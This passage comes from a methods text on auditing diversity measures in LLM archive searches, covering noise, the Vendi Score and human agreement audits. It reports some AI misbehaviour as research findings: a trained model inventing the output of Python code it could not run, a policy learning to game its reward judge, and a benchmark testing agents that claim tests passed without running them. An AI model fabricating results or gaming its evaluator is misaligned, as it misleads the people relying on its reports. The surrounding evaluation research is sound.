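Researchers can also test whether archived programs are useful. Guo and colleagues used archived solutions to create tests for 50 new functions, then counted how many kinds of unusual input, such as empty or negative values, the tests covered. Tests created from QD-LLM's archive covered 4.2 kinds per function, compared with 3.1 for an archive built by an earlier method. The QD-LLM archive also filled more cells, so some of the gain may have come from having more programs to choose from. Comparing equal numbers of programs from each archive would help separate the effect of having more programs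 from that of the programs themselves.

### Separating noise from gaming

Some cells may exist only because a policy behaved unusually on one run. Suppose a policy makes one, two or three tool calls with equal probability, and an archive has a cell for each number. Repeated runs can fill all three cells with copies of the same policy. Some of the 75 cells lost in the invariance test could have come from such chance variation.

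To check for inflated diversity, the experimenter can rerun every archived policy and rebuild the archive from the new descriptors. A single rerun of each policy isn't enough, because the copies often land in different cells again. In this example, they would fill 2.1 cells on average. If the experimenter averages each copy's descriptor over 20 runs, the average falls in the middle cell about 99% of the time.

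| Why three copies are in different cells | Filled cells after one rerun each | Filled cells after averaging many reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.1 on average | 1 |
| A fixed number of idle calls in each copy | 3 | 3 |

The experimenter can then apply the invariance test to the rebuilt archive, so that noise doesn't affect the result.

Guo and colleagues summarise earlier work on uncertain quality-diversity, which studies searches where both quality and descriptors are noisy. One aim is to find policies with reproducible results, even if their quality is slightly lower. One method, Extract-MAP-Elites, periodically takes policies out of the archive and re-evaluates them.

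QD-LLM uses a simpler version. It stores three evaluations for each archive entry, compares entries by their median quality and re-evaluates 10% of them each generation. This reduces the advantage of a lucky quality score, but Guo and colleagues leave explicit modelling of descriptor uncertainty to future work. A set of steering vectors could therefore keep a cell that it reached through one unusual output.

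A better safeguard is to calculate quality and descriptors from new runs after the search. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for RePPO, a method that trains a group of policies to behave differently from one another. They used 256 new runs per policy for simulated robots, 32 complete games for Atari and eight attempts per problem for language models.

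A learned descriptor can change during a search, which can move a policy to a different cell even if its behaviour stays the same. AutoQD, for example, updates its descriptor five times during a search. When comparing archives from different stages, the experimenter should place all the policies in new archives using the final descriptor.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It doesn't need a grid, so it can compare groups of different sizes. The calculation starts with a matrix $K$ that contains the similarity between every pair of items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. If $\bar\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, scaled to sum to 1, the score is

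$$\mathrm{VS}(K) = \exp\left(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \log \bar\lambda_i\right).$$

The Vendi Score of four items ranges from 1 if they are identical to 4 if they are completely different. But the score depends entirely on the similarities in $K$. In the earlier padding example, identical answers had a cosine similarity of 0.5 once unrelated text made up half of each embedding. Four such answers would have a score of 2.9, although they contain only one solution.

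The diversity score also depends on the scale used to turn distances into similarities. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis set it so that two policies at the median distance have a similarity of 0.5. If an experimenter calculated the median separately for each archive, an archive of near-copies could score as highly as a widely spread one, because the scale would shrink with the distances.

RePPO's results for language models show how a descriptor can determine what the Vendi Score measures. Hedayatian and colleagues trained groups of five models to solve math problems and rewarded them for differing in their use of Python code, explicit checking, mathematical symbols and formatting. They compared each group with five models trained independently.

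| Model | Training | Vendi Score | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Independent | 1.04 | 42.3% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePPO | 1.85 | 41.3% | 71.5% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Independent | 1.03 | 56.0% | 79.3% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | RePPO | 2.57 | 55.0% | 79.1% |

The Vendi Score rose substantially, but the groups solved almost the same share of problems. Hedayatian and colleagues report that the models differed mostly in presentation. In one problem, all five Qwen3 models counted the ways to seat six girls and two boys, with the boys together, by treating the boys as a single unit. One model then added Python code to confirm its answer.

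This model included Python in 92% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It made up the output, which matched what the code would have printed only half the time. The models also differed somewhat in method. On a problem about the area of a triangle, four of the five models used Heron's formula, while the fifth calculated the height.

Testing whether a classifier can tell the models apart has the same weakness. A classifier identified which Qwen3 model had written a solution 82% of the time with RePPO, compared with 41% after independent training and 20% by chance. A consistent writing style for each model would be enough to produce this result.

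Another common measure, the Vendi Score multiplied by average quality, has the same problem. For Qwen3, accuracy barely changes, so the product rises with the Vendi Score, from 0.44 to 0.76. Removing poor policies helps only if the quality threshold is high enough. On the Ant robot task, Hedayatian and colleagues raised the threshold from their usual 10% of the best policy's score to 25%, because robots that stood still with different feet on the ground could earn enough reward for staying upright to pass at 10%.

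With different descriptors, RePPO did find a useful new strategy. In the Atari game Seaquest, the descriptors record where the submarine operates. All the independently trained policies stayed near the sea floor, while RePPO's policies spread across different depths. In four of five training runs, RePPO's best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

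## Agreement audits against human strategy labels

The automatic tests find only the surface edits that an experimenter thinks to try, and none of them counts strategies. An agreement audit addresses this by having people compare policies and checking how often the descriptor matches their judgments.

### Running an audit

For the constructed agent that repairs faulty programs, an audit could run as follows:

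1. Write down what counts as a different strategy, with examples of clear and borderline cases. Writing a new test to isolate the fault would count as different from following the error message, but reading the same files in another order would not.
2. Finish the search, then draw random pairs of policies from the archive. Add some pairs that the descriptor put in the same cell.
3. Hide the descriptor values, cell numbers and quality scores, and shuffle the pairs.
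4. Have at least two people label each pair "same", "different" or "can't tell" without consulting each other.
5. Measure how often these people agree. If they often disagree, revise the definition and label a new sample.
6. Settle the disputed pairs, for example by asking a third person, and compare the final labels with the descriptor's.

A MAP-Elites archive holds only one policy per cell, so any two archived policies count as different under the descriptor. The extra pairs in step 2 test whether the descriptor also merges different strategies into one cell. Each pair matches a saved discarded candidate with the policy that held its cell.

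Showing annotators a few pairs twice also helps. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used duplicated questions to measure each annotator's consistency. An annotator who answers the same question differently the second time is probably guessing or applying the definition loosely, so their disagreements with other annotators may not reflect a different idea of strategy.

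### Why the sample must come from the finished search

Checking the descriptor only once, on ordinary solutions before spending money on a search, could be badly misleading, because the search keeps the variants that the descriptor classifies as new, including those it misclassifies.

Suppose the descriptor correctly leaves 95% of surface edits in their parent's cell, and a search makes 10,000 variants, of which 9,900 are surface edits and 100 use new strategies. If every new strategy and every misplaced surface edit fills an empty cell, the archive gains 100 new strategies and 495 surface edits. About 83% of the newly filled cells then contain surface edits rather than new strategies.

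If most cells filled early, a small random sample could miss a kind of surface edit that became common only near the end, so the sample should include plenty of cells filled late. An experimenter could take half the pairs from cells filled in the last quarter of the search, report their results separately, and weight them by their true share when estimating the rate for the whole archive.

Training can make the problem worse by teaching a policy to produce more solutions that the descriptor mislabels. Lee and colleagues tested this with a judge model that grouped correct solutions by approach. They used it in place of DIVER's diversity measures and gave correct solutions in smaller groups larger bonuses. In one version, each solution in a group of size $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. They kept a different judge, which they had checked against human labels, out of training.

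The table shows the average number of approaches that each judge found among 16 correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Judge used for the reward | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO without a diversity reward | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.66 | 1.43 |

The judge that supplied the reward counted almost as many approaches after training with that reward as after plain GRPO, while the separate judge counted a fifth fewer. Before training, the separate judge had counted more approaches than the reward judge, but this order reversed within the first few training steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce solutions that only the reward judge classified as different.

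Two other versions of the reward gave similar results. The experiment used only one model size, and its evidence is disagreement between two judges rather than new human labels. The result is still a strong reason not to rely on an accuracy figure measured before training. It is also relevant to *Rewarding the Rare*, whose judge supplies a similar training signal, although that method multiplies the advantage by a weight instead of adding a bonus.

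### Calculating kappa and the false novelty rate

Suppose an audit of the repair agent's archive produces these labels for 100 pairs:

| | People: different | People: same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor: different | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Descriptor: same | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The descriptor agrees with people on $30 + 25 = 55$ pairs, or 55%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the descriptor called 70% of pairs different at random, and people independently called 35% different, they would agree on

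$$0.70 \times 0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.65 = 0.44$$

of the pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $P_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $P_e$, as a share of the most it could:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.55 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.20.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The same formula also measures agreement between two annotators. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for three or more annotators. *Aligned Machine* (2026) used it for pairs with three human labels.

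The false novelty rate uses only the first row of the table. People called 40 of the 70 supposedly different pairs the same, so the rate is $40/70 = 57\%$. Its approximate 95% interval is

$$0.57 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{70}},$$

or 57% plus or minus 12 percentage points. Narrowing this to 5 points would take about 380 pairs that the descriptor calls different. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If one badly misplaced policy appears in ten pairs, the true uncertainty is larger, so each policy should appear in only one pair where possible.

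The false novelty rate is usually more useful than kappa for an archive, because kappa depends on how many same-cell pairs the experimenter adds to the sample. With the error rates in this example, kappa would be 0.26 in a sample with equal numbers of same-cell and different-cell pairs, and 0.04 in a sample with 95% different-cell pairs. The false novelty rate would be 57% in both.

But an archive can have a low false novelty rate and still contain many copies. In the earlier 48-cell example, six strategies filled eight cells each, yet the rate was only 14.9% because most random pairs used different strategies. An audit should also estimate the number of strategies, for instance by having people group a random sample of policies by strategy.

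### Comparing whole groupings

Sorting can save annotators effort when a descriptor or judge groups several solutions at once. Comparing eight solutions pair by pair takes 28 judgements, all of which an annotator can settle by sorting the solutions into groups.

The adjusted Rand index compares two such groupings. Let $N$ be the number of possible pairs, $A$ the number that the descriptor puts in the same group, $B$ the number that people put in the same group, and $S$ the number that both put in the same group. The index is

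$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{\frac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/N}.$$

The term $AB/N$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

Suppose people sort eight solutions into two strategies of four solutions each, and the descriptor sorts them into four groups of two. Then $N = 28$, $A = 4$ and $B = 12$. If the descriptor has split each strategy in half, all four of its same-group pairs share a strategy, so $S = 4$ and the index is 0.36. If each of its groups contains one solution from each strategy, $S = 0$ and the index is −0.27. The descriptor produces four groups in both cases, so counting groups couldn't distinguish them.

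The index equals Cohen's kappa calculated over every possible pair, so it is not useful on a MAP-Elites archive without the discarded candidates. When every policy has its own cell, $A$ and $S$ are both 0, and the index is 0 whether a strategy fills two cells or all of them.

### A blind check of archived stories

The closest thing to an audit of an archive search is a 2023 study by Bradley and colleagues. They took five texts from each of 28 experiments, from different parts of the range between two opposites, such as romance and horror. The six annotators were drawn from the paper's authors and their colleagues, and did not see the model's scores. Two annotators read each of the 140 texts, rated its quality and labelled it as one opposite, the other or neither.

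The two readers chose the same category 73% of the time, and the language model that supplied the descriptor agreed with a reader equally often. The model's agreement rose to 82% on texts where the readers agreed with each other, and to 95% when neither of them had chosen the neutral category. If the model and the readers both used the categories in the proportions in which the texts were selected, chance agreement would be 36% and kappa about 0.58.

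This is good evidence that the descriptor's broad categories were meaningful to readers after the search, but it doesn't test the individual cells. The model placed texts in 20 cells along each axis, and the comparison merged cells 0 to 8 into one category and cells 11 to 19 into another. The archive would treat texts in cells 0 and 8 as different, but readers could agree with the model on both without noticing any difference between them.

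The readers also rated quality on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed by 0.9 points on average. Bradley and colleagues found no correlation between the model's scores and human ratings among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1, and they suggest that people may have preferred texts with slightly lower scores. Such a narrow range would weaken any correlation, so the finding alone doesn't prove that the search exploited the model. But MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so errors at the top of the scale affect an archive more than errors elsewhere.

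Agreement also changed with the judge's prompt. For story genre, the model agreed with readers 80.0% of the time without examples in its prompt, but only 50.0%, 66.7% and 56.7% of the time with two, four and eight examples. The samples were small, but the results suggest that experimenters should repeat the audit after changing the prompt, even when the change looks like an improvement.

### Coverage of known human methods

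In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu and colleagues compared a trained model's solutions with published human methods. They collected human solutions, usually three to five, to each of 20 difficult AIME problems and merged those that shared a core plan. They then measured cover@32, the share of the resulting methods that appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts.

The trained model covered the same number of methods as the original model on 16 problems and more on the other four. On one geometry problem it found all five human methods, while the original model found two. On a counting problem it found three of four, while the original model found one.

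These results suggest that training added some real methods, since padding or rewording can't turn one published method into another. But the sample is small. If the two models were equally good, one model would still win all four untied problems one time in eight. The comparison also counts only correct solutions, so a model could cover more methods just because it made fewer mistakes with methods it already tried.

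The comparison also does not test the accuracy of the judge used in training, because it measures the variety of the final solutions. Auditing the judge would mean having people group the same eight attempts that the judge had grouped. Hu and colleagues describe the matching but report no figure for agreement between annotators.

### Labels for the steps of an agent

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for stable differences in how models behave as agents. A language model labelled the steps of 27,803 trajectories with ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, retrieval and reflection. Zhao and colleagues turned the labels into features, including the share of each behaviour and how often one follows another. An archive could use the same features as descriptors.

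To check the labels, one person annotated 56 steps from eight trajectories. Each step could have several labels.

| Behaviour | Steps labelled by the person | Steps labelled by the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 0.11 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 9 | −0.16 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All ten behaviours | – | – | 0.30 |

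The overlap between the labels can be calculated from the counts and kappas. The person and the model agreed on only eight grounding steps and no evaluation steps. Even for retrieval, which had the highest kappa, the model identified only four of the 11 steps the person had labelled.

This agreement is too weak to support using the labels for individual policies, although eight trajectories are too few for a precise estimate. Averaging over thousands of trajectories reduces random errors, but not consistent ones such as labelling one behaviour as another. The model labelled twice as many planning steps as the person did, so a policy could fill a "planning" cell by writing sentences that the model mislabels as plans. With only one annotator, it is also impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from unclear categories.

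### Why 81% agreement can be weak

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real agent sessions to test models for undesirable behaviour, such as claiming that a program passed its tests without running them. The model being tested continues a session from just before the original agent misbehaved, and three judge models score its next response. Two annotators independently scored a sample of the responses without seeing the judges' scores or being told which model wrote each response.

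On 84 responses, the judges and annotators agreed on pass or fail 81.0% of the time, the same rate at which the two annotators agreed with each other. The annotators passed only 16.7% of responses, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time.

Kappa, which removes this advantage, was 0.40 between the judges and annotators and 0.31 between the annotators themselves. The judges were therefore about as reliable as a person on this task, but neither was very reliable. The judges were also more lenient, averaging 2.46 out of 5 compared with 1.68 for people.

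The published evaluations asked people quite different questions:

| Evaluation | What people judged | Sample | Agreement with the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and colleagues | Which of three categories a text belongs to | 140 texts, two people each | 73% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which behaviours a step contains | 56 steps, one person | Kappa 0.30 |
| Min and colleagues | Whether a response passes a set of scoring rules | 84 responses, two people each | 81.0%, kappa 0.40 |
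| Lee and colleagues | Whether two solutions use the same approach | 80 pairs, two people each | 85.0% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The 73% for story categories probably reflects stronger agreement than the 81.0% for agent responses, because chance agreement was much lower for the stories. A judge that reliably recognises bad responses may still be unable to tell whether two good responses use the same strategy.

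Only Lee and colleagues asked the question that an agreement audit needs to answer, but they studied mathematical solutions rather than an archive. A literature search found no published archive search that had run the full audit, which requires blind labels for pairs from the finished archive and a cell-level comparison. Bradley and colleagues came closest. They used blind labels of archived texts, but the labels assigned categories and did not compare strategies.

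### People disagree about what a strategy is

One objection to audits is that there may be no correct answer for the descriptor to match. In Lee and colleagues' study, two of 17 annotators labelled each pair, and they disagreed on 16 of the 80 pairs, even though all 17 had at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field. In *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), five people rated how fundamentally stories differed, beyond details such as character names. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings are fully consistent, was only 0.49.

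Experts can also disagree about whether two solutions use the same strategy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted solutions to 80 competition problems by strategy. In one problem, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving out one cube. One strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and ignore the last, which gives $9!/(2!\,3!\,4!) = 1{,}260$ towers. Another is casework, which counts the towers separately for each colour that could be left out. Yang and colleagues treat this casework as equivalent to complementary counting, which subtracts the unwanted arrangements from a larger total. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), which measures differences between solution methods, gives casework and complementary counting as an example of two fundamentally different strategies.

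Careful definitions reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues defined strategies separately for each problem, based on the decisive step in the argument. Pairs of coders agreed on 93.3% of labels for 30 problems, with a kappa of 0.865. The coders had often chosen different names for the same strategy, so Yang and colleagues matched the names before measuring agreement.

A more specific definition doesn't always improve agreement. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared annotators who used a general definition of diversity with annotators who used one written for each type of task. Overall agreement rose only slightly, from 0.897 to 0.904. For one type of task it rose from 0.873 to 0.964, but for another it fell from 0.921 to 0.861. It therefore makes sense to test a definition on a small sample before labelling hundreds of pairs.

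Annotators can also label each pair at several levels of detail. For the 70 pairs that the descriptor called different in the constructed audit, the results might be:

| What must differ for two repairs to count as different | Pairs that people call the same | False novelty rate |
|---|---|---|
| The general method | 52 | 74% |
| The decisive step | 40 | 57% |
| Any step that affects the repair | 21 | 30% |

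Readers who disagree about the definition can then choose the row that suits their purpose. The 21 pairs in the last row are copies under all of these definitions.

Reporting disputed pairs separately is also useful. Lee and colleagues' separate judge agreed with the final human labels on 85.0% of the 80 pairs, so it made 12 errors. Only two were among the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed. The other ten were among the 16 disputed pairs, whose final labels came from the authors, so the judge did no better than guessing on those pairs.

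### People may also respond to length and format

Annotators may mistake a longer or neater solution for a different method, an error that descriptors can also produce, and this would make the archive look better than it is. Suppose annotators wrongly call 10% of same-strategy pairs different. If they label 40 of 70 pairs the same, the true number is about $40/0.9 = 44$, and the false novelty rate is 63% instead of 57%.

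An experimenter can estimate this error by planting pairs with known answers. Some pairs could contain a solution and a padded or reformatted copy of it. Others could contain two different known methods written at the same length and in the same layout, to check that annotators don't label every pair as the same strategy.

Another remedy is to give annotators normalised traces, which present every trajectory in the same form. For the repair agent, each trace could list the evidence the agent used, the decisions it made and the final change to the code. *Reasoning Path Divergence* similarly gives a judge model a step-by-step summary of each solution and tells it to ignore superficial differences in wording or calculation.

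Summaries can introduce errors. A language model writing one may repeat a policy's false claim about its method or omit the one step that made the method different. Annotators could label some pairs from the normalised traces and others from the originals, with different people labelling the two versions of each pair. If the two versions often get different labels, someone should find out whether the original format misled the annotators or the summary omitted something important.

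### People may not recognise an unfamiliar strategy

Open-ended search is supposed to find methods that people haven't thought of, so a list of known strategies could miss its most valuable results. Yang and colleagues built their reference list of 217 strategies for the 80 problems from solutions that people had posted online. When they asked four language models for several solutions to each problem, the models produced 50 valid strategies that weren't on the list. None of these would count toward a measure such as cover@32.

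Comparing pairs avoids part of this problem, because an annotator can see that two methods differ without having a name for either. Yang and colleagues' procedure is useful when an audit needs a list. They labelled unmatched solutions as new, checked that these were valid, and revised the list when the models' solutions revealed a distinction it had missed.

An annotator may still mistake an unfamiliar method for a familiar one, or think an ordinary method is new because its explanation is complicated. Specialists can examine these cases, and the deletion tests described earlier can show whether the unusual step contributes to the result. If some pairs remain unclear, the audit can report a range. Suppose people call 40 of the 70 pairs the same and 20 different, and can't tell for the other ten. The false novelty rate in the sample is then between 57% and 71%, depending on how many of those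 ten are the same.
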